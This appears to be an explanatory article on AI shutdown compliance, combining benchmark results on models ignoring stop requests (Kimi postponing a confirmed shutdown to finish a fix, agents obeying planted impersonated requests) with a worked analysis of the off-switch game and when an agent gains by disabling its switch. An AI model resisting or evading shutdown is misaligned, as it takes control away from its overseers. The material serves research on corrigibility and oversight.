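| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

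Without a signature check, the models that ignored the most genuine requests were mostly the hardest to fool. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests but stopped for only one planted request, while Gemini usually obeyed both kinds. A model that can't tell who is asking risks either ignoring a genuine request or obeying a false one, as the agent did when it shut itself down for a stranger who used its owner's name. Each model received only 32 planted requests, all with the same wording, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the difference between stopping for 26 of them and stopping for none is too large to be chance.

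On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the controlling program had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a software fix but not submitted it. Given the budget warning, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Nearly a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses were less worrying, because the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

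In most cases of non-compliance on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without refusing the request. A monitor that searches for refusals would miss these cases. Compliance also depended on when the request came. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen ignored 21.6 per cent of requests near the start of a session and 2.9 per cent near the end, mainly because it was more likely to treat an early request as suspicious. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent over the session.

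Four models complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on their failure rate at 0.1 per cent, but those tests came from only 50 sessions. If a model's response depended entirely on the session, there would be only 50 independent tests and the limit would be about 6 per cent. The right limit is probably between the two, and neither applies to requests worded differently from the six in the study.

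Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat transcripts, with the shutdown exchange included, averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. This is encouraging for tests built from real sessions, though the tested models may not recognise the same things as the judges.

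### Why a compliance score does not measure the stop path

In ShutdownMod, the request always arrives, and the test has no broken link, expired login or queue of waiting orders. The researchers block any command the model issues after the request, and note that a model's decision to terminate doesn't prove its process has shut down for good. In the wholesaler's deployment, a program would still have to end the workers, empty the queue and revoke the credentials.

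A good score therefore does little to reduce failed stops when the stop path is unreliable. Suppose the wholesaler can stop the model only by sending it a message, and the system that delivers the message fails 21 per cent of the time because staff test it only once a year. Even if the model obeys every message it receives, 21 per cent of stops will fail. Replacing a model that ignores 1 per cent of requests with one that ignores none would hardly change the overall failure rate.

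A poor score doesn't rule out a reliable stop either. Qwen ignored more than a tenth of the requests on Terminal-Bench, but a gateway can reject its orders as quickly as Fable's. The score matters more for a category 1 stop, which gives the agent time to finish or reverse its work. A model that ignores the request will waste that time, and staff will have more half-finished orders to sort out after the credentials expire.

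Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only how models respond to a request to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making that request would look fully compliant.

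## Whether the agent has reason to leave the switch alone

An agent with enough access could preempt a request to stop by disabling the stop button or sending its orders before the manager sees them. Whether it has reason to do so depends on its goals and on what it expects the person at the button to do.

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of this decision. Dylan Hadfield-Menell devised it with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that when Russell spoke to other AI researchers about the dangers of advanced systems, the possibility of simply turning a system off kept coming up. Hadfield-Menell thought people were missing a fairly simple point about incentives, and the four wrote the paper partly to demonstrate it.

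### Why a fixed objective makes shutdown a loss

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that survival helps with almost any goal, so even a robot that is indifferent to its own survival has to avoid shutdown if shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. Russell's short version is that a dead robot can't fetch the coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Omohundro's argument to answer people who say that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) accepts the argument and proposes the unusual remedy of making shutdown the system's main goal.

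Suppose the wholesaler's agent is considering a large order of a new brand of juice. If the purchasing manager wants to stock the brand, the order is worth +10 to her. If she has decided against it, the order is worth −20, because staff will have to sell off the juice at a loss. Placing no order is worth 0.

An agent that is certain the order is worth 10 points can only lose from a shutdown. If it expects the manager to press the button by mistake one time in twenty, it loses half a point on average by leaving the button alone. Disabling the button carries no penalty in this simple case, so the agent disables it.

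Uncertainty alone doesn't change this. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the manager wants the brand. On average the order is then worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent cannot learn more about what the manager wants, it can average the two possibilities and act as if the order were certain to be worth 1. It would lose that value if it were shut down, so it still has a reason to avoid shutdown. The uncertainty matters only if the agent can learn something from her decision to press the button.

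### Three choices and a reply

The game has two players, a robot and a human, who in the wholesaler's case are the agent and the manager. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly how much she would gain or lose from the action it is considering. This amount is U. The human knows U but can't write her preferences down completely enough for the robot to work it out.

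The robot moves first, and can do one of three things:

- It can act without asking, for example by disabling the switch. The human gets U.
- It can tell the human what it wants to do, leave the switch working, and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.

| Robot's choice | If the human would press the switch | If she would not |
|---|---|---|
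| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the game, the robot decides whether the human can use the switch. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why the human doesn't just turn the robot off, Hadfield-Menell replied that the game is meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the system must have a way to bypass it.

The game has only one round, and the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such complications, including a second human, to later work. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues have since shown that private information can lead even a robot with the right goal to resist shutdown. The game also leaves out the suppliers and care homes that the wholesaler's orders affect.

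The robot's *incentive to wait*, written Δ, compares waiting with the best alternative:

Δ = value of waiting − the larger of (value of acting, value of switching off)

If Δ is positive, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. If Δ is negative, the robot should either act or switch itself off, whichever is worth more.

In the juice example, acting is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the manager never makes a mistake. If the agent waits, she approves the order when she wants the brand and stops it when she doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The incentive to wait is 7 − 1 = 6.

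### Theorem 1: waiting for a faultless human

By Theorem 1 in the paper, Δ is never negative if the human always makes the right choice, and it is positive if the robot also thinks the action might either help or harm. In the second case, waiting is strictly the best choice.

The proof takes five steps:

1. A faultless human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives her U or 0, whichever is larger.
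2. Acting gives her U. Waiting does equally well when U is positive and better when U is negative, because it avoids the loss. On average, it gains the probability of harm times the average harm. In the example this is 0.3 × 20 = 6.
3. Switching off gives her 0. Waiting does equally well when U is negative and better when U is positive. On average, it gains the probability of a benefit times the average benefit, here 0.7 × 10 = 7.
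4. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, because the robot compares waiting with the better alternative. Neither gain can be negative, so Δ can't be either. In the example it is 6.
5. If the robot gives some probability to a benefit and some to a harm, both gains are above zero, and so is Δ.

The result also holds with more than two possible values. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel room. As far as the assistant can tell, the room is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18.

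The theorem also holds for an agent that is nearly certain, but the incentive becomes small. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the manager wants the juice, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ falls from 6 to 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled the agent's beliefs about U as a bell-shaped distribution. The incentive grew as the distribution widened and shrank as its mean moved away from zero in either direction.

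At complete certainty the incentive disappears. Let π be the probability that the human allows the action. If the robot is certain that U is positive, its best alternative is to act, so:

Δ = πU − U = −U(1 − π)

If it is certain that U is negative, its best alternative is to switch itself off, so:

Δ = πU − 0 = πU

Neither expression can be above zero. The first reaches zero only if the human is certain to allow the action, and the second only if she is certain to stop it. A robot that is certain therefore gains nothing by waiting for a faultless human and loses by waiting for anyone else, which is the paper's Corollary 1. (The preprint and the conference version appear to print these two cases the wrong way round. As printed, Δ could never be negative, which would contradict the corollary.)

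Such a robot can still be wrong, because even if it knew the human's preferences perfectly, it might lack some other fact. For example, the wholesaler's agent could know exactly which brands the manager likes but not know that the supplier is about to go bankrupt.

### Asking as a way to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to an older result about the value of information, the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) goes through the proof and identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner.

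The proof uses the fact that someone who waits for the evidence can choose the best action for each possible result, while someone who decides now has to choose one action for all of them. The person who waits could still make the other person's choice every time, so she can't do worse. She does better unless the same action is best for every result.

In the off-switch game, the human's decision gives the agent evidence about whether its planned action is good. The agent would order the juice if it couldn't ask the manager. If the manager says no, the agent learns that the order would have lost 20 and avoids that loss. It expects a no 30 per cent of the time, so asking is worth 6 on average (0.3 × 20).

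Lightning could also switch a robot off, but it would provide no such evidence. If lightning strikes regardless of what the manager wants, the order is worth 1 on average whether or not lightning strikes, and waiting for it can only reduce that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this explains why Soares and colleagues managed, at best, to make a robot indifferent to its switch. In the earlier model, a button press was, like the lightning, a random event unrelated to the value of the action.

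As Neth points out, though, learning what someone thinks is different from deferring to her. Good's decision-maker may look at the evidence and then ignore it, whereas a robot that waits gives the human the final decision. This makes no difference if the human is never wrong. But suppose the manager gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that she wants the juice. If she says no, the agent should still think there is about a 92 per cent chance that she made a mistake, so it would place the order if it could.

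Waiting and acting lead to different outcomes only when the human presses the switch, in which case acting is worth U and waiting is worth 0. So a simpler way to state the condition is that waiting is better than acting exactly when the robot would expect the action to do harm if it learned that the human had pressed the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly describes a press as evidence that continuing was bad "by the agent's own lights".

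The game therefore gives a robot reason to accept only the shutdowns it would agree with once it knew about them. Filan called this "calculated deference" and said it made him nervous, because the robot might be wrong about what he wants. He would prefer a robot that stopped even when it thought stopping was a bad idea.

*The Veto Variable* adds that the robot may have other sources of the same information. If the wholesaler's agent could look up the decision about the juice in the company's planning documents, it could get the full 7 points without asking the manager. It might then prefer to disable the switch, read the documents and decide for itself.

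### How many mistakes the robot can tolerate

Real managers make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether or not she wants the brand. She then approves a good order with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This is more than the 1 point the agent gets from acting, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, so the manager only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

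An agent that is 99 per cent sure its order is good can tolerate much less error from the manager. Waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, which beats 9.7 only if e is below about 2 per cent, because good orders now far outnumber bad ones. In 1,000 proposals, a manager with a 2 per cent error rate wrongly stops about 20 of the 990 good orders, losing 10 points each time, and rightly stops nearly all of the 10 bad ones, saving 20 points each time. The losses and savings roughly cancel out.

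| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Waiting beats acting if the manager errs less than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

An agent that learns from experience may move down this table. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the robot's uncertainty fell over time in a many-round version of the game that he and Smitha Milli studied.

People don't usually make all mistakes at the same rate. In the original paper, the human is more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action worth U is:

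π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she makes no mistakes, and as β grows her error rate approaches 50 per cent. With β = 10, she would wrongly stop the good juice order 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 4.4 for the agent that is 70 per cent sure.

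Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that no particular formula is needed to find the robot's best choice, which depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

### Theorem 2, term by term

Theorem 2 separates what the robot gains from the human's judgement from what it loses when she overrules it. It applies when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², a measure of how widely the belief is spread:

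Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

In the first term, π′ is the slope of π, which measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value. E[π′] is the average slope over the values the robot thinks U might take. The slope is steep for a human who distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and flat for one who presses at random. Multiplying E[π′] by the variance gives the benefit of the human's judgement. If the robot is only slightly uncertain about U, the variance is small, so even excellent judgement adds little benefit.

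The second term is the loss the robot would expect from corrections if they happened at random. A correction, C, happens when the human overrides the robot's best guess, either by pressing the switch when the robot expects the action to help or by allowing the action when the robot expects harm.

The formula can be derived in three steps:

1. If μ is zero or more, the best alternative is to act. Waiting differs only when the human presses the switch, and the robot then gives up U. So Δ is the average of −U(1 − π).
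2. If presses had nothing to do with U, that average would be −μ times the probability of a press. But they are related, so the robot has to add the covariance of U and π, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.
3. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off. Waiting differs only when the human allows the action, so Δ is the average of πU. This equals μ times the probability that she allows it, plus the same covariance.

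In both cases, Δ is the covariance minus |μ| times the probability of a correction. For a bell curve, the covariance equals the variance times the average slope, which gives the theorem. (The paper's proof appears to swap the cases for positive and negative μ, as in the corollary, but its final formula is correct.)

The covariance version works for any belief, including the two-outcome belief about the juice:

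| Agent's confidence | Manager | Covariance | Cost of corrections | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Never errs | 6.30 | 0.30 | 6.00 |
| 70% | Errs 10% of the time | 5.04 | 0.34 | 4.70 |
| 70% | Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 99% | Never errs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 99% | Errs 10% of the time | 0.24 | 1.05 | −0.81 |

With the coin-tossing manager, the covariance is zero and only the loss from corrections remains. In the last row, the manager is quite a good judge, but the agent is so sure of itself that her judgement is worth only 0.24 to it. The loss from her corrections is more than four times as large. If a human were more likely to stop good actions than bad ones, the covariance would be negative and waiting could never be best.

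### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, so it has little uncertainty. Something might be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly identify the problem or respond sensibly.

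Using the numbers from the juice example, if the car is 99 per cent sure that driving on is right and the toddler presses at random half the time, letting the toddler decide is worth about 4.9 and driving on is worth 9.7.

An adult may not always do much better. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that someone who has been thinking about something else needs time to take in the traffic again, and until then may make worse decisions than the car would.

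The example is persuasive because we can see that the passenger is a toddler. A robot in the game has to rely on its own estimates of how often the human errs and how likely its action is to be good. If the wholesaler's agent is 99 per cent sure of an order, it should wait for a manager who errs 1 per cent of the time but bypass one who errs 3 per cent of the time. To be reasonably confident that a manager's error rate is below 2 per cent, it would need to see her make about 150 consecutive decisions without a mistake. An agent that has seen fewer, or that misreads a few sensible refusals as errors, may bypass a competent manager.

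### A switch that may fail

The game assumes that the switch works, but the same arithmetic can include a faulty one. Suppose the manager never errs, but the stop path sometimes fails. Let q be the probability of failure on demand, meaning that an order goes ahead after she tries to stop it. Let r be the probability that a false stop halts an order she approved. Assume that the agent knows both rates, that neither depends on how good the order is, and that acting without asking avoids false stops.

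A good order now goes ahead with probability 1 − r, and a bad one with probability q. Waiting is therefore worth:

7(1 − r) − 6q

For an agent that is 99 per cent sure, it is worth 9.9(1 − r) − 0.2q.

| State of the switch | Waiting, agent 70% sure (acting is worth 1) | Waiting, agent 99% sure (acting is worth 9.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 7 | 9.9 |
| Fails to stop half the time | 4 | 9.8 |
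| Never stops anything | 1 | 9.7 |
| False stops 1% of the time | 6.93 | 9.80 |
| False stops 5% of the time | 6.65 | 9.41 |

In the agent's calculation, a false stop is equivalent to a manager wrongly refusing, and a failed stop is equivalent to a manager wrongly approving. Neth considers a related case in which the human answers correctly but a noisy channel sometimes reverses her "yes" or "no".

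If the switch is dead, the order goes ahead whether or not the agents ask, so neither agent has a reason to bypass the switch, but both have a reason to repair it. A working switch would raise the value of waiting from 1 to 7 for the less certain agent, so repair is worth 6 points to it. Uncertainty alone therefore gives an agent a motive for the repairs that Soares and colleagues wanted from corrigible systems. But repair is worth only 0.2 points to the agent that is 99 per cent sure, and that agent will leave the switch broken if fixing it takes more effort than that.

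An agent that expects its action to do harm reacts differently. If there is only an even chance that the manager wants the juice, ordering it is worth −5 and waiting is worth 5 − 10q. If the switch fails more than half the time, this agent does best to switch itself off.

False stops give an agent a reason to bypass the switch. With q at zero, the agent that is 70 per cent sure would tolerate a false-stop rate of up to 6/7, or about 86 per cent, while the agent that is 99 per cent sure would tolerate only about 2 per cent. If the switch also fails to stop half the bad orders, the second agent's limit drops to 1 per cent, because the switch provides less benefit to offset the false stops.

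The more confident agent also misjudges what makes a good switch. One extra false stop per hundred good orders lowers its score by about 0.1 points, and it would accept a switch that fails nearly half the time to avoid that loss. An operator that asks such an agent to reduce false stops should therefore check that the switch still stops orders when it should.

Leases and second channels make a stop more reliable, but they also cause false stops, which can give the agent a reason to bypass the stop. The calculation suggests two ways to prevent this.

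One is to reduce the loss from a false stop. If a false stop only pauses the juice order, and the delay reduces the order's value from 10 to 9, the agent that is 99 per cent sure will tolerate false stops about 20 per cent of the time, ten times as often as before.

The other option is to put the stop where the agent can't avoid it. Suppose every order has to pass through the gateway, whether or not the agent has asked the manager. A false stop at the gateway then reduces the value of acting without asking and the value of waiting for an answer by the same proportion, so it gives the agent no reason to skip asking the manager.

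### The cost of too much uncertainty

Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to wait, but it can also make the robot worse at choosing what to propose, so a designer has reason not to maximize it.

Suppose the agent has to pick one of ten brands of juice. The manager wants only one of them. Picking it is worth 10, and picking any other is worth −20. Sales data point to the right brand 70 per cent of the time, and the manager is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

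| How reliable the agent thinks the data are | What it does | What this is really worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, which is correct | Proposes the brand and waits | 5.7 |
| 99% | Orders the brand without asking | 1 |
| Worthless | Switches itself off | 0 |

The overconfident agent disregards the manager's judgement. The agent that ignores the data would have to propose a brand at random and would be wrong nine times out of ten. The manager would occasionally let a bad order through, so proposing a brand would lose 0.9 points on average.

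Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar result in a model where a designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows roughly what customers want, and each customer can give the robot an imprecise estimate of how much she would value an action. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat these estimates as less precise than they are. The robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful.

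The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The same is true in the juice example. With only two brands, the agent that ignores the data would still guess right half the time, so proposing one would be worth 3.5 instead of nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that giving AI systems a reason to accept oversight will become harder as the systems' decisions become more complex.

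## When uncertainty does not make the agent defer

In the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what the manager wants has reason to wait for her decision. The game assumes that the agent's list of her possible goals contains no mistakes, that she knows everything it knows, that she can rank every outcome, and that no other agent is competing with it. Researchers have since dropped these assumptions one at a time, and in several of the resulting games the agent bypasses the switch even though it is trying to help.

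### Beliefs and mistakes of any shape

For the case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied most closely, a bell-curve belief and a human who errs less often when more is at stake, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which the robot stops waiting. It waits if:

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ (2β)

As before, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, and β is the human's unreliability. Suppose β is 10 and the standard deviation, σ, is 10 points. The wholesaler's agent waits only if μ, the order's expected value, is between −5 and 5. If σ is 20, the range widens to −20 to 20.

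A real manager may make a different pattern of mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues handle any pattern by treating a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to describe a mistaken person as trying to harm her own interests. But the description doesn't affect the robot's decision, because the human has only two possible answers, so a mistaken human gives the same answer as one with the opposite goal.

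Acting without asking is then better than waiting if:

chance the order is good × chance she stops a good order × average gain > chance it is bad × chance she stops a bad order × average loss

(The inequality in the preprint appears to contain a misprint. This version follows from the paper's definitions.)

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that an order is good, and that a good order gains 10 points while a bad one loses 20. A careful manager stops every bad order but also one good order in five. Waiting for this manager's decision loses an expected 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 points from stopped good orders and saves 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 points from stopped bad ones, so waiting is better by 0.2 points. A lax manager never stops a good order but catches only one bad order in five. Waiting then loses nothing and saves 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 points, so the agent has twice as much reason to leave the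 switch with the lax manager.

### A mistake in the agent's program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers wrongly describe the human's possible goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot works out a person's goals from her behaviour.

In Carey's game, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. Nine times out of ten, the agent's program contains these values. Otherwise, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, and the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

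The faulty agent is uncertain which case it is in, but it calculates that the risky action is best in both, so it always takes it. If the human orders it to shut down, it ignores her. It assumes that she nearly always chooses what is best, so it can explain her order only as a mistake. In one game out of 20, the fault coincides with the harmful case and she loses 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy makes the game worth playing.

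Carey then tried some repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and stop any agent that disobeys. This earns her 0.9 points on average.
- If the hard-coded agent can avoid the place where the order would reach it, the faulty version does so, and the expected loss returns.
- If the agent receives a large reward for shutting down, the faulty version stops, but so does the sound one, and neither does any work.

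Smitha Milli and colleagues, who defend the uncertainty approach, had already proposed a check for such faults. They suggested that a robot should obey the human for a trial period while predicting what she will ask for, and keep obeying her if its predictions are poor. Carey describes a fault that passes this check. If the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, its predictions during the trial will be perfect. Once it starts acting for itself, it may take the bad action every time.

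Carey chose numbers that make the game a losing one, so the example isn't evidence of how common such faults are. But an off switch is meant for cases in which the system already has a fault, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems apply only if the agent's model of the human is correct. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

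### Learning without asking

The agent that would rather read the planning documents than ask the manager illustrates an objection called *fully updated deference*, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the authors of *Corrigibility*, and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent that has learned all it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who defends the approach. (An assistance game is one in which an AI tries to achieve a person's goals without knowing in advance what they are.)

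In the article's example, an AI has three theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer runs to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories that seem equally likely. If it picks one, it has an even chance of being right. If it accepts shutdown, the humans will go on to pursue what they want. Accepting shutdown is therefore the better choice as long as the humans would achieve at least half of what the AI is aiming for. If a million theories remained instead of two, the humans would need to achieve far less.

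Yudkowsky's side adds that the AI can also resist shutdown, find out which of the remaining theories is right, and then act on it. By the AI's own standards, this is better than guessing or shutting down. It is a disaster for the humans if they wanted neither paperclips nor staples, because no amount of evidence will lead the AI to a goal that isn't among its theories.

Russell replies that this can happen only if the designers give every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. If they leave out the exact goal but include one that achieves 99.9 per cent of it, people are probably still much better off than without the AI. He also points out that continuing to observe is itself an action. The AI has reason to ask first if observing might do harm, for example by using up scarce resources, and there is nothing to object to if observing is certain to be harmless.

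Yudkowsky argues that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. The AI can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. Even a perfect rule for learning human goals would produce an AI that does what people want but doesn't let them change the rule.

An agent can run out of evidence while it is still uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases in which the same behaviour suits two different goals. Suppose the manager wants either full shelves or a bulk discount, and the agent thinks both equally likely. A large order of rice is her only good choice if she wants full shelves, and one of two equally good choices if she wants the discount. When she places the large order, the agent's confidence that she wants full shelves rises only from 50 to 67 per cent, even if she never makes mistakes.

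Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nothing can correct. Carey's example supports Yudkowsky, since a single typing error removed the true goal from the agent's list of possible human goals. Russell's point about observation is persuasive for a limited agent like the wholesaler's, because reading planning documents harms nobody if staff can still block the orders afterwards.

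### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that affects the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the agent different information. Even if both want the same outcome and the human is perfectly rational, the agent sometimes does best by not deferring to the human.

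In their main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent obtains code written for the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
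| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Over the four combinations, the average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

Suppose instead that the agent runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. If the user knows this, she can infer from the question that the code is new. She refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

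The agent can solve this by telling her which code it has. She can then allow only the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2, and the agent can always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human already knows it.

Partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or the agent more messages to choose from, can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version. If she learns the full number, the agent runs one type of code without asking. In another example, an agent that always waits almost never does so once it has one more message to choose from.

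Garber and colleagues argue that even strategies that give the user the best possible score can be a problem, because a score may not capture everything people want. An agent that skips the question may therefore do something people would have refused. They leave open how often this happens in practice. For the wholesaler, this means every request for approval should include the sales data, the supplier's terms and anything else the agent used.

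Requests for approval also take up the manager's time. Garber and colleagues cite work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original game's main results hold only if asking for human feedback does not reduce the payoff. The agent that is 99 per cent sure of its juice order gains only 0.2 points by waiting, so it will not ask if interrupting the manager reduces the payoff by 0.3 points.

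### Preferences that cannot be ranked

The off-switch game gives each action a single value. But the manager may care about both low prices and local farms without having decided how to weigh them against each other. If a new juice is cheaper but comes from abroad, she may be unable to call it better or worse than the current brand.

Benavoli and colleagues model a human who sends the robot examples of her choices so that it can estimate her values. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot's estimate improves as it sees more comparisons, but it can never learn exactly how much she prefers one risotto to another, because her choices show only which one she prefers. When two risottos are almost equally good, she may choose at random. Using real machine-learning models, the paper confirms that a robot certain of her values has no reason to defer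 to such a person.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider people whose preferences don't form a single ranking. One way to model such a person is to rank the options on several scales and keep every option that no other beats on all of them. Both brands of juice would then remain, since one is better for prices and the other for local farms.

This undermines the argument for waiting, because Theorem 1 assumes that a faultless human allows an action whenever its value is zero or more. If the manager can't rank the two brands, the new juice has no such value. She may answer arbitrarily, and an agent that treats her answer as evidence will learn something false. Designers could have the agent present both brands to her whenever neither is better on every scale, but they would have to add that rule, since it no longer follows from maximising one value.

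### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues show that agents which are corrigible separately may not be corrigible together. In their example, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Both systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act immediately, wait for its government or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is the value to country A and the second is the value to country B:

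| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A does best by waiting, which is worth 5 instead of 4. The same is true of B when A is off, so each system is corrigible when it runs alone. When both are running, it is stable for both to wait or for both to act, because neither system gains by changing its choice alone. If both act, each gets 3, and a system that switched to waiting would get 2.

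Whether A waits therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will act with probability p and otherwise wait. Acting is then worth 3p + 4(1 − p) to A and waiting is worth 2p + 6(1 − p), so acting is better if p is more than two-thirds. Each system may be willing to obey its own government and still act first because it distrusts the other.

Agrawal and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it depends largely on the rivalry between the countries. In their main model, all the agents receive the same payoff but may hold different beliefs about it. If the payoffs are certain and the human is faultless, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off.

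An operator with several agents can prevent such a race by sending all their actions through one gateway, so that no agent can act before the others. Rival companies and countries usually have no shared gateway.

### Designs that do not rest on uncertainty

Other researchers have tried to make an agent accept a stop even when it is sure of itself.

| Design | What the designers change | Intended effect |
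|---|---|---|
| Indifference to shutdown | Shutting down pays the agent as much as carrying on would have | The agent neither seeks nor avoids the button |
| Safe interruptibility | Interruptions don't affect what the agent learns about its task | The agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions |
| No preference about running time | The agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for equally long | The agent makes no effort to run longer |
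| Ranked objectives | Accepting oversight outweighs anything the agent could gain from its task | The agent always waits for a human |
| Shutdown as the main goal | The agent most wants to switch itself off | An agent that becomes capable of escape shuts down instead |

Soares and colleagues studied indifference in 2015, building on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. Carey tested a simple version in the game with the mistyped reward. This version works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off. If avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, such as letting the agent reuse the button's computing hardware for its task, the faulty agent avoids it. Designers could try to set the compensating reward so that the agent is exactly indifferent at every moment, but then nothing determines which option it chooses. If they break ties in the human's favour, the agent defers in every situation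 where it can shut down, so there is little point in giving it any autonomy.

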